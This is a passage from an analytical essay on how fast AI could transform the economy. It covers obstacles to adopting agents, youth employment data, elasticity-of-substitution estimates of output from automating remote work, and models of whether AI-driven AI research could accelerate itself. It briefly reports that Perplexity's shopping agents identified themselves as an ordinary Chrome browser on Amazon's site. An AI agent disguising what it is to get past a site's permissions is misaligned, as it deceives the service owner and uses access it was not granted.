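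The firm can reduce the risk by letting the agent read but not send, or by requiring a person to approve each payment, but either measure makes the agent less valuable. For example, the office worker with 300 delivery dates to change would need five hours to do it by hand, at a minute each. An agent could make the changes almost immediately, but if a person spends 20 seconds approving each one, the job still takes 100 minutes. In Yang's data, Computer stopped to ask for approval in 24.2% of sessions.

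Better models might resist these attacks more reliably, in which case firms could relax the restrictions. Liability is a harder obstacle to remove. Doctors use AI to transcribe notes and sometimes for a second opinion, but in 2024 only about 12% used it to help with a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor cite malpractice law, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices as reasons doctors won't simply hand over their decisions. Even if an AI system made fewer mistakes than a doctor, it would still be unclear who pays for them. An insurer could cover those mistakes for a fee, but it would first need a record of how often and how badly the system fails.

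Software owners can also refuse to let agents in. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 because Perplexity's Comet agents shopped on Amazon's site while identifying themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. In March 2026, a federal court barred the agents from password-protected Amazon accounts, and Perplexity appealed. The case weakens the argument that an agent able to use a screen needs no cooperation from the software's maker, because the agent still needs permission even if it needs no technical help.

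These restrictions apply less to work that a firm can check and undo. A developer can reject a pull request before it reaches a customer or revert it afterwards, but a payment or a diagnosis is harder to reverse. This is one reason to expect firms to adopt agents for code and research well before they do for jobs that require access to money or patients.

### Evidence on jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026, *No Widespread Displacement...*) found no general fall in employment in the occupations where AI is most capable. We would expect such a fall if agents were already replacing many employees. But they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

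This seems to conflict with Yotzov and colleagues' survey, in which most executives reported no effect on employment, but both could be right. If young people in exposed jobs make up 2% of a firm's staff, a 19% fall in their number reduces the total by only about 0.4%. A firm can also reduce their number by hiring fewer graduates, without dismissing anyone, and its managers may not think of that as an effect of AI.

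It is harder to tell whether AI caused the gap. Firms cutting costs for any reason often stop hiring beginners first, and software companies had hired unusually many people during the pandemic. Comparing exposed and unexposed jobs removes influences that affect all young workers equally, but it can't remove the effect of a slump that happened to hit the exposed industries hardest.

Evidence from within firms leaves it unclear whether AI helps experienced workers more than junior ones. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 27% for developers in the most junior category and by 42% for senior ones, but the differences between the engineering grades were too small to be statistically reliable. Earlier research on writing and customer support found the largest gains among less experienced workers. In programming, though, the people who can check AI's work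 are mostly experienced. A firm might therefore hire fewer junior developers even if AI makes each one more productive, because it doesn't have enough people to review their work.

For judging the speed of a takeoff, the size of the effect matters more than its exact cause. A 19% gap in one age group and one set of jobs is substantial for those affected, but much smaller than the change that would follow if agents took over remote work. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected AI to increase it by 0.5%.

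### What a fast transition could still be consistent with

The flat earnings figures and the missing downloads count against the claim that agents as good as today's transform firms as soon as they are available. They are weaker evidence about an agent that could do a whole job, because much of the gain was lost in steps that today's agents left to people. If a later agent could also plan the product, review the code and handle exceptions, both the 64% and the 36% in the earlier calculation would shrink. A modest improvement in the agent could then produce a large increase in output.

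Permission, liability, limited demand and physical work such as roofing would remain obstacles. For a fast transition across the whole economy, these would also have to give way within a few years, and the adoption data show little sign of that. The best evidence for it is how quickly one software company moved its code review to AI, but that company was unusually favourable to AI and could undo its mistakes.

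The findings fit most easily with a takeoff that begins inside AI laboratories. A laboratory can use its own agents without waiting for other firms to adopt them, and it can give the agents whatever access it considers safe. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish narrow abilities, such as finding more efficient ways to train a model, from the broad abilities that most paid work requires. In their account, AI could get much better at improving AI without much effect on the rest of the economy. They also note that people might keep doing research even when AI can do it as well and as cheaply, because of regulation or slow adoption.

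Narayanan also objects to this scenario. Like Su, he thinks developers have little more to gain from internet data. He argues that AI now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades on real roads. Slow adoption would therefore hold back the technology itself, because developers would lack the experience they need to improve it. This is a good reason to doubt that a laboratory could produce an excellent AI property manager without contact with property management. It applies less to AI research, where the laboratory can run its own experiments and see whether they worked.

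In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove bottlenecks in the outside world. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

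## What would automating all remote work do to the economy?

Suppose AI could do all remote work, and firms had overcome the obstacles to using it. People would still do the work that needs someone present, such as nursing, building and cooking. Matthew Barnett estimated for Epoch AI that the US economy would then produce between about twice and more than ten times today's output, and he considers the higher figure more likely. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses nearly the same equation and finds a gain of less than a fifth. The estimates differ mostly because they use different values for the elasticity of substitution.

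### The elasticity of substitution

The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If remote work becomes 1% cheaper compared with non-remote work, firms increase the ratio of remote to non-remote work by σ%.

When σ is below 1, the scarce input limits output. A construction firm with unlimited free architects would have better drawings, but it could build few extra houses without more bricklayers. It would also spend a shrinking share of its money on architects. Agriculture's share of the economy shrank in a similar way, from more than half in many pre-industrial societies to 1–2% of US output today. When σ is above 1, an input that gets cheaper takes a growing share of spending. Barnett's example is textiles in the industrial revolution, when powered looms made cloth much cheaper and the industry became a key part of Britain's economy.

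### Barnett's two cases

Barnett uses a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution. With every quantity measured relative to today's level, it is

*Y* = [0.34 *R*^ρ + 0.66 *N*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

*Y* is output, *R* is remote labour and *N* is non-remote labour, and all three equal 1 today. The weight of 0.34 comes from Barnett's estimate that people could do 34% of US job tasks remotely.

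He multiplies remote labour by 100 to 1,000 and assumes that about half of the displaced remote workers move to non-remote work. If 34 of every 100 workers do remote work now, 17 of them move, and the number of non-remote workers rises from 66 to 83, so *N* is 83/66, or about 1.26.

In Barnett's pessimistic case σ is 0.5, so ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

*Y* = 1 / (0.34/*R* + 0.66/*N*).

With 100 times as much remote labour, this is 1 / (0.0034 + 0.525), or about 1.89. With 1,000 times as much it is 1.90, and with an infinite amount it would be 1.91. Barnett rounds this to a doubling. If none of the displaced workers moved to other jobs, the limit would be 1/0.66, or about 1.52, so a large part of the gain comes from these moves.

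In the optimistic case, σ is 10 and ρ is 0.9. With 100 times as much remote labour, the first term is 0.34 × 100^0.9, or about 21.5, and the second is about 0.8. Output is then 22.3^(1/0.9), or about 31 times today's level. With 1,000 times as much remote labour, output is about 300 times today's level. Barnett's own claims are more modest than these results. He thinks a tenfold expansion is probable and a hundredfold one is "not out of the question".

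The same calculation for other elasticities gives these multiples of today's output:

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the remote labour | 1,000 times the remote labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 17 | 130 |
| 4 | 26 | 240 |
| 10 | 31 | 300 |

At low elasticities, extra AI workers soon stop raising output. At elasticities above 1, output depends mostly on the number of AI workers. Barnett estimates that running ten billion of them would take the equivalent of roughly 250 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and that the world could have that much computing power in the early 2030s. He assumes each worker needs 10^14 calculations per second. If each needed ten times as much, the total would rise to roughly 2.5 billion H100s.

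When σ is above 1, neither input is essential. With σ at 10 and 100 times as much remote labour, the formula gives about 30 times today's output even if *N* is zero, meaning that nobody farms, builds or nurses. An elasticity of 10 might be accurate for small changes in the mix of work, but it can't be right for changes this large unless robots do the physical work, which Barnett's question excludes.

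### How much work is remote?

To get the 34%, Barnett had the language model GPT-4o label every task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and he checked a small random sample himself. GPT-4o labelled all five of the most important tasks as remote in only about 13% of occupations. Even if AI could do every remote task, people would still do some of the important work in most occupations.

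Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. They inferred this from survey answers about working conditions, such as whether people in an occupation use email less than once a month or work outdoors every day. Barnett suggests that the two results differ because Dingel and Neiman asked who could stay at home during a pandemic, when people accepted remote versions of services they would normally want in person.

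Estimates from human labellers are also imprecise. *Who and how many can work from home?* used online workers' judgments of task descriptions to estimate that 38% of Norwegian jobs can be done from home, with a lower bound of 24% and an upper bound of 51%. If those bounds applied to Barnett's pessimistic case, output would rise to between 1.5 and 3.1 times its old level. That range is wide, but much narrower than the one from changing the elasticity.

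The 34% is also a share of tasks, but the formula should weight tasks by what people earn from doing them. Remote work pays better than average. The 37% of jobs that Dingel and Neiman count as remote account for 46% of US wages. Using both figures raises the limit in the pessimistic case from 1.9 to about 2.4, so Barnett's low estimate may be too low in this respect.

### What the pandemic showed about substitution

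Barnett's main evidence for a high elasticity comes from 2020, when roughly a third of US workers switched to working from home within weeks. Output fell by about 9% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and Barnett thinks much of that fall may have come from the millions of people who stopped working altogether. He argues that output should have fallen far more if remote work were a poor substitute for work in person. By fitting his formula to US data, he estimated an elasticity of 12.9, though he says to take the exact value with "a huge grain of salt".

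But the lockdowns only tested whether office work needs an office. They didn't test whether more office work can make up for a shortage of nurses, because accountants did the same work at home as before, and hospitals didn't replace nurses with office workers.

Barnett concedes that the data might be better explained if people could always have done a very large share of tasks remotely, but worked in person because it made them slightly more productive. He argues that the conclusion would be the same, since AI could then take over more of the economy. This supports his claim that output would more than double, but not the tenfold increase. With an elasticity of 0.5 and half of the displaced workers moving, output rises tenfold only if three-quarters of all work is remote.

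The output figures for that period are also doubtful. When doctors began seeing patients by video, care may have got worse in ways the official statistics didn't record.

### Estimates from other kinds of work

Because the pandemic evidence is weak, Barnett also looks at pairs of inputs that economists have studied for longer. Remote work mostly uses the brain, so he treats skilled and unskilled labour as a stand-in for remote and non-remote work. He relies on a meta-analysis that suggests an elasticity of about 4. The published version, *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2024), gives a mean of 4 and a lower bound of 2, after correcting for some results being more likely to get published than others.

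An earlier paper by the same economists, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought* put the elasticity for the United States at 0.6 to 0.9. With 1,000 times as much remote labour, output would rise 2.3 to 7.3 times at those values, compared with 240 times at an elasticity of 4. In any case, skilled and unskilled labour are only a loose stand-in for remote and in-person labour. Surgeons are highly skilled but have to be in the room, and many call-centre workers have no degree but could work from home.

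For his pessimistic case, Barnett uses the elasticity between food and other goods, which studies often set at around 0.5. Other goods substitute poorly for food, since a starving person gets little benefit from a better refrigerator. Barnett considers 0.5 unrealistically low for remote work, but Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They base this figure on research into how easily machines and buildings (*capital*) replace labour. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and two methodological problems. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the one between capital and labour, because firms can also replace labour by moving whole tasks from people to machines.

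Their other evidence is the share of US business income that goes to computers and other information technology. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. Agriculture followed the same pattern, which suggests an elasticity below 1.

None of these studies measures how well remote work can replace physical work. The computer figures are perhaps the closest comparison, since they concern a digital input that became vastly cheaper, and they support the pessimistic case. The main reason to be cautious about this comparison is that computers have always needed people to tell them what to do, while an AI system that can do a whole remote job would need much less instruction.

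### Weak links

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that hold back output *weak links*. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had available in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert next. The weak-links idea is the same as the O-ring model, with tasks in place of teammates.

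The argument has a simple mathematical form. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changes. With σ below 1, output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2% of the US economy. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. With σ at 0.3, the gain would be about 0.9%.

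Labour receives two-thirds of output, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this, or a third of the economy, pays for cognitive tasks a remote worker could do. If σ is 0.3, infinite productivity at all of those tasks raises output by about 19% (a factor of 1.5^0.43). The gain is 50% if σ is 0.5, and output rises to about 3.4 times its old level if σ is 0.75.

The 50% from the weak-links calculation is nearly the same as the 52% that Barnett's formula gives when nobody changes jobs, so his pessimistic case describes the same mechanism. Barnett also counts the displaced workers who move into physical work, and at an elasticity of 0.3 they contribute more of the gain than the AI does. How soon that gain would arrive depends partly on how quickly office workers can retrain for physical jobs such as electrical work.

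Jones and Tonetti's formula also implies that most of the benefit comes late. If AI were infinitely productive at 95% of all tasks, including physical ones, output would rise to only about 3.6 times its current level with σ at 0.3. Automating the last 5% would remove that limit. Jones and Tonetti list work that people will probably still do for decades, including running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building, and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that AI won't create more land or natural resources.

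The remaining physical tasks need not stay a weak link, however. If remote work cost almost nothing, most of the money would be in those tasks, and billions of AI engineers could work on robots to do them. Jones and Tonetti's own history of automation supports this objection. They estimate that 87% of the growth in US business productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had been confined to the tasks they already did in 1950. The calculation of 19% assumes that machines take on no new tasks beyond remote work, so it is a good estimate of the effect of automating remote work alone but a poor forecast of what would follow.

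### A higher level of output, or faster growth?

Barnett's calculation compares two sizes of economy and doesn't estimate how long the change would take or whether the faster growth would continue afterwards. If output rose over ten years to 1.9 times what it would otherwise have been, that would add about 6.6 percentage points to annual growth during the decade. Growth would then return to its old rate, though the economy would stay 1.9 times as large.

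A lasting rise in the growth rate has a smaller effect at first and a much larger one later. If growth rose permanently from 2% to 4% a year, output after 33 years would be 1.9 times what it would have been at 2% growth, and after a century it would be seven times that level.

The one-off gain could still count as dramatic. If the world economy grew by a factor of 1.9 in a decade on top of its usual 3% annual growth, it would double in seven or eight years, about half the shortest doubling time in Davidson's historical series. That is still too slow for Christiano's definition of even a slow takeoff, which requires a doubling in four years. A tenfold rise within a decade, or about 26% growth a year, would double output in three years.

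Growth stays high only if the larger economy keeps producing new ideas or more inputs. Barnett leaves this out. His formula has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output, but he thinks more inputs have historically also led to better technology. He therefore considers even his optimistic case conservative in this respect.

Jones and Tonetti model a feedback loop in which automation yields ideas and the ideas allow more automation. In US business as a whole since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If that continues, growth reaches only about 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, where the gap is 9.5 points, growth passes 6% by 2030 and incomes in the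 model become infinite around 2060. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary.

Long-run growth depends on whether people keep some tasks permanently. If they do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. In the slower version of their model, the economy's path looks the same for about 75 years whether or not people keep some tasks permanently. Decades of ordinary growth would therefore be weak evidence that an explosion can't happen.

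Critics think both versions are too slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% in 2040, compared with 13% in the faster version, because the writer expects automation to come earlier. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that economists and AI researchers disagree about growth largely because economists take bottlenecks so seriously.

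### Will the value come from broad automation or from research?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI will affect the economy mainly by automating work of many kinds. Many people at AI companies instead expect research to be the main route. Erdil and Barnett point out that US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and that official estimates attribute 0.2 percentage points of that to private firms' R&D. Including public research brings the figure to about 0.4, or a fifth of the total. Investment in machines and buildings accounts for about half, and the rest comes from things like better management and learning on the job.

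They also compare elasticities of output, which measure how much output rises when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. A 1% rise in labour raises output by about 0.6%, which they think is probably five times the effect of a 1% rise in research. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They think AI will create most value by doing the work employers spend most on. The larger economy could then reinvest its output and keep accelerating, perhaps to ten times today's growth rate.

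Historical shares may understate the importance of research. Firms invest in new machines partly because research has improved them, so some of the growth that statisticians credit to investment would not have happened without research. Jones, for instance, treats ideas as the source of all long-run growth. Erdil and Barnett answer that even if research explained all productivity growth beyond what extra labour and capital contribute, its elasticity would be about 0.3, half that of labour.

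They also expect broad automation to come before automated science. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judge that pure reasoning is enough for only six. Among the five most important tasks, which include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples, it is enough for only one. An AI system that could do all 14 tasks could probably do most other jobs too.

This is persuasive for medicine but less so for AI research, where the laboratory equipment is a computer. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why AI companies might automate their own research early:

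- AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them pays even if each AI worker is expensive to run.
- Researchers can discard bad ideas and keep the good ones. An unreliable system with occasional brilliant ideas would be more useful in research than in surgery.
- AI research has little regulation, and AI companies already have the expertise and detailed records of how their own staff work.

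The reply accepts that broad automation might add more to output, but argues that research on AI, chips and weapons would add more to a country's power. Research could also matter more for the speed of a takeoff, because a laboratory that automated its own work might bring forward the date when AI can do everyone else's. Erdil and Barnett doubt this, because they expect a shortage of computing power for experiments to slow research down.

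The two views imply different amounts of warning. If Erdil and Barnett are right, waves of automation will disrupt the labour market and change public opinion well before growth becomes explosive. If AI companies automate their own research first, the most important changes could happen inside a few firms while employment and output still look normal.

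## When would AI research by AI systems keep accelerating on its own?

AI research by AI systems would keep accelerating if each improvement added more research effort than was needed to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not include this comparison.

If this feedback is strong enough, it produces *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even when outside inputs such as human labour and computing power stay fixed. A *software intelligence explosion* is self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Fully automating AI research wouldn't guarantee either one. A laboratory could replace all its researchers with AI, speed up a great deal at once, and then slow down as ideas ran short. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that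 the feedback has recently been a little over half as strong as it would need to be, but the estimate depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

### Jones's law

Most models of this process start from an equation that Jones, the economist behind the weak-links argument, published in 1995:

rate of improvement = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

- *A* is the level of technology. Here it stands for *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If developers can train an equally good model with half the computing power, *A* has doubled.
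- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.
- λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and *A* has quadrupled, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth they did before.

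Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ *L*^λ / *A*^β

If the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls as *A* rises. To keep the growth rate steady, a laboratory has to hire more researchers, and each doubling of research effort then produces λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio, called the *returns to research*, is 1.2 when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5.

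### When AI supplies the labour

Hiring is slow, but an AI laboratory could get more researchers by making its AI run on less computing power. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of a single AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the system needs half as much computing power, so the same chips can run two copies of it.

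If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and the total never exceeds eight months however many doublings there are.

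Jones's law gives the general rule. If *C* is the laboratory's fixed computing power, the amount of AI labour is *L* = *CA*. Substituting this into the law gives

rate of improvement = δ *C*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β)

and therefore

growth rate = δ *C*^λ *A*^(λ−β).

Each doubling of efficiency now adds AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and makes new ideas harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if the returns to research, λ/β, exceed 1.

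The table compares two cases that differ only in λ. In both, β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a month.

| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (λ/β) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Growth rate after ten doublings | Twice the initial rate | Half the initial rate |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 7.5 months | 14 months |
| Time for the eleventh doubling | 15 days | 2 months |

Progress could be very fast even if it doesn't sustain its own acceleration. In the case where progress slows down, AI efficiency still doubles ten times in 14 months, an increase of about a thousand-fold. Forethought gives a less favourable example, in which returns are 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in a little under a year.

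The ratio λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference λ−β determines how sharply. With λ at 0.9 and β at 0.75, this ratio is again 1.2, but the growth rate doubles after fewer than seven doublings of efficiency instead of ten.

Ord, who proposed the constant failure rate for agents, examines this equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He uses *r* for the exponent 1+λ−β, while Forethought uses it for λ/β. Both pass 1 at the same point, but in the first column of the table one would be 1.1 and the other 1.2, so their published values of *r* aren't interchangeable.

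Ord also points out that the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with each AI researcher no cleverer than before. Developers could also make their AI systems more intelligent, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound. However, the substitution *L* = *CA* could overstate the amount of AI labour, because *A* measures how efficiently developers can train a model, while the number of copies depends on how efficiently they can run it. The two have improved at roughly similar rates, but that need not continue.

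### How large are the returns to research?

Researchers can estimate λ/β before AI does any research, by comparing how fast efficiency has grown with how fast research effort has grown. Forethought reports estimates that Epoch AI made for several fields:

| Field | Estimated returns to research |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
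| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, which favours a software intelligence explosion. The estimate for vision is the most relevant to current AI systems, and a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI found a value at least as high for language models. But the range for vision runs from 0.8 to 2.4, and progress would slow down if the true value were below 1.

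The vision estimate also measures effort by the number of researchers. AI researchers need chips for their experiments, so if the supply of chips grew faster than the number of researchers, total effort grew faster than the headcount suggests, and the true returns would be lower than the estimate. An intelligence explosion on fixed chips would not have that growth in computing power, so it matters how much past progress depended on it.

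### A condition for partly automated research

The test λ/β > 1 applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition that also covers the period when people still do part of it. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments into a single measure of research effort. Acceleration sustains itself if

returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to efficiency > 1.

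Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when the other rises by 1%. Suppose efficiency rises by 1% and the resulting better AI increases research effort by *x*%, where *x* is the product of the two responses. The extra effort raises the growth rate by λ*x*%, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas lowers it by β%. Growth speeds up if λ*x* is greater than β, which gives the condition (λ/β) × *x* > 1.

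If AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, *x* is 1 and the condition reduces to λ/β > 1. Today *x* is probably below 1, because a better model helps with only part of the work. High returns to research could make up for a smaller *x*, so acceleration could in principle become self-sustaining before AI has automated every research task.

### Is the feedback already strong enough?

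To apply the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from its results on many benchmarks. They fill in the three factors as follows.

- The returns to research are about 1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and computing power devoted to research.
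- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. This comes from comparing models' ECI scores with the computing power used to train them, and assumes that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling computing power. A doubling of either adds about 4.5 ECI points.
- There is almost no direct evidence on the response of research effort to capability, so they calculate how large it would need to be. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, the threshold is roughly 15% more research effort for each ECI point.

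Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

Recent experience suggests a smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside the coding agent Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported an *uplift* of about four, meaning that AI multiplied their output by four. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09^16 is about 4. The product of the three factors is then

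1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56.

Doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by about 48%, but the acceleration would need a 100% increase to sustain itself.

Even 9% may be too high, because the fourfold uplift is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely overstates the gain. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold uplift over the same 16 points would be 4.4% per point, which would lower the product to 0.28.

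Research also needs computing power, which doesn't increase when engineers work faster. By one estimate, salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort, four times as much labour increases effort only 1.6 times (4^(1/3)). That is a gain of about 3% per ECI point, which lowers the product to 0.19.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If uplift rose only from 1 to 1.15 over the first eight points and from 1.15 to 4 over the last eight, the recent product would be just above 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

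### What if algorithms are improving faster?

The calculation also depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly improvement, but they also list other estimates. For leading models these range from 2.5-fold, which covers only the initial stage of training, to tenfold, which covers all software improvements. They don't repeat the calibration for each estimate, but it takes only simple arithmetic on their figures:

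| Yearly growth in efficiency | Returns to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point | Product, at 9% per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

The returns in the last row are log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1. If nothing else changes, the tenfold estimate raises the product from 0.56 to 1.18, and acceleration would already sustain itself.

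But other things would probably change too. The last row assumes that research effort still only triples each year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, though that share may have started very small. If total research effort grew more than about 3.7-fold a year, the product would fall below 1 again.

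The tenfold estimate is also hard to reconcile with a capability response of 6.5. Together they imply that better algorithms add 15 ECI points a year, and training compute, which has historically grown four- to fivefold a year, would add another 9 or 10. Yet Anthropic's models gained only 16 points between February 2025 and about June 2026, or roughly 12 a year. If efficiency does rise tenfold a year and training compute has kept to its trend, capability must respond about half as strongly as assumed, and the product returns to about 0.6.

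This check is also rough, because developers have disclosed little about training compute since 2024, but it suggests that the 1.18 comes mostly from combining incompatible estimates. The product is probably below 1, though the evidence is too weak to rule out a higher value.

### How the development cycle limits acceleration

The conditions so far say whether progress accelerates but leave out the time it takes to turn an improvement into a better AI researcher. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this delay. His central quantity resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the number of new infections that each infection causes:

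reproduction number = χ*a* / σ

Here *a* is the boost that a small gain in AI's research ability could give to later research, χ is the fraction of that boost that remains after testing, integration and training, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effect of each improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the reproduction number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

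For example, with *a* at 3, χ at 0.5 and σ at 2, the reproduction number is 0.75. If the laboratory then found a better way to test and use its AI systems' ideas, raising χ to 0.8, the number would be 1.2, even though the AI systems were no more capable. People can also remain involved throughout, provided they don't hold up too many good ideas.

In Burtsev's simplest model, hiring more researchers or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. A laboratory could therefore advance quickly with a reproduction number below 1, and one whose number had just passed 1 might show no change for some time. Rapid improvement on benchmarks is weak evidence of whether the number is above or below 1. A better sign that it is above 1 would be that each gain in research ability produces a larger gain in the next cycle.

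The length of the cycle also limits the speed of the feedback. However much research a laboratory does, the effect of an improvement can't grow faster than ln(*R*)/τ, where *R* is the reproduction number and τ is the delay. If *R* is 2 and the delay is six months, the effect can at most quadruple in a year. If the delay were three months, it could grow up to 16-fold in a year.

Acceleration can also end. In Burtsev's model, σ rises as researchers exhaust their current approach, and the reproduction number eventually falls below 1. A new approach could raise the number again, so acceleration might come in several bursts with slower periods between them.

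Cunningham and colleagues describe another way for a burst to end. Suppose building a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process need 100 times less computing power, the total falls by slightly less than half. Further improvements to the same process reduce the total very little.

Nobody has measured the parameters of Burtsev's model, so he chose values that illustrate different patterns. Without feedback, he sets the interval between AGI and superintelligence at 72 years. Weak feedback, with a reproduction number that never reaches 1, shortens it to 53 years, and the strongest feedback he considers shortens it to less than six months. These scenarios aren't forecasts, but they show that in the model, feedback can shorten the interval by 19 years without becoming self-sustaining.

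### Several laboratories, or a million researchers

A group of laboratories can pass the threshold even if none of them would alone. Suppose each unit of improvement in either of two laboratories produces 0.7 units there in the next cycle and 0.4 units in the other laboratory, which learns about it from publications or new employees. Each laboratory's own reproduction number is 0.7. But if both start with one unit of improvement, each has 1.1 units after a cycle, and the total keeps growing.

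In one of Burtsev's scenarios, which use invented parameters, three laboratories share their advances freely and go from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Three secretive laboratories take 6.1 years, although they put in more research effort and have shorter cycles. A laboratory could therefore correctly conclude from its internal data that its own feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration, even while the industry as a whole is accelerating.

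Adding AI researchers within one laboratory may speed up progress less than Jones's law implies. Under that law, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, whether there are a hundred researchers or a hundred million. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. For example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would need several rounds of designing, installing and testing improvements.

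AI research has similar limits. Many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and extra chips can't remove all of the delay. A million AI researchers would also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other's experiments and combine what they learned. They could share code and records instantly, which people can't, but copies of the same model tend to miss the same things.

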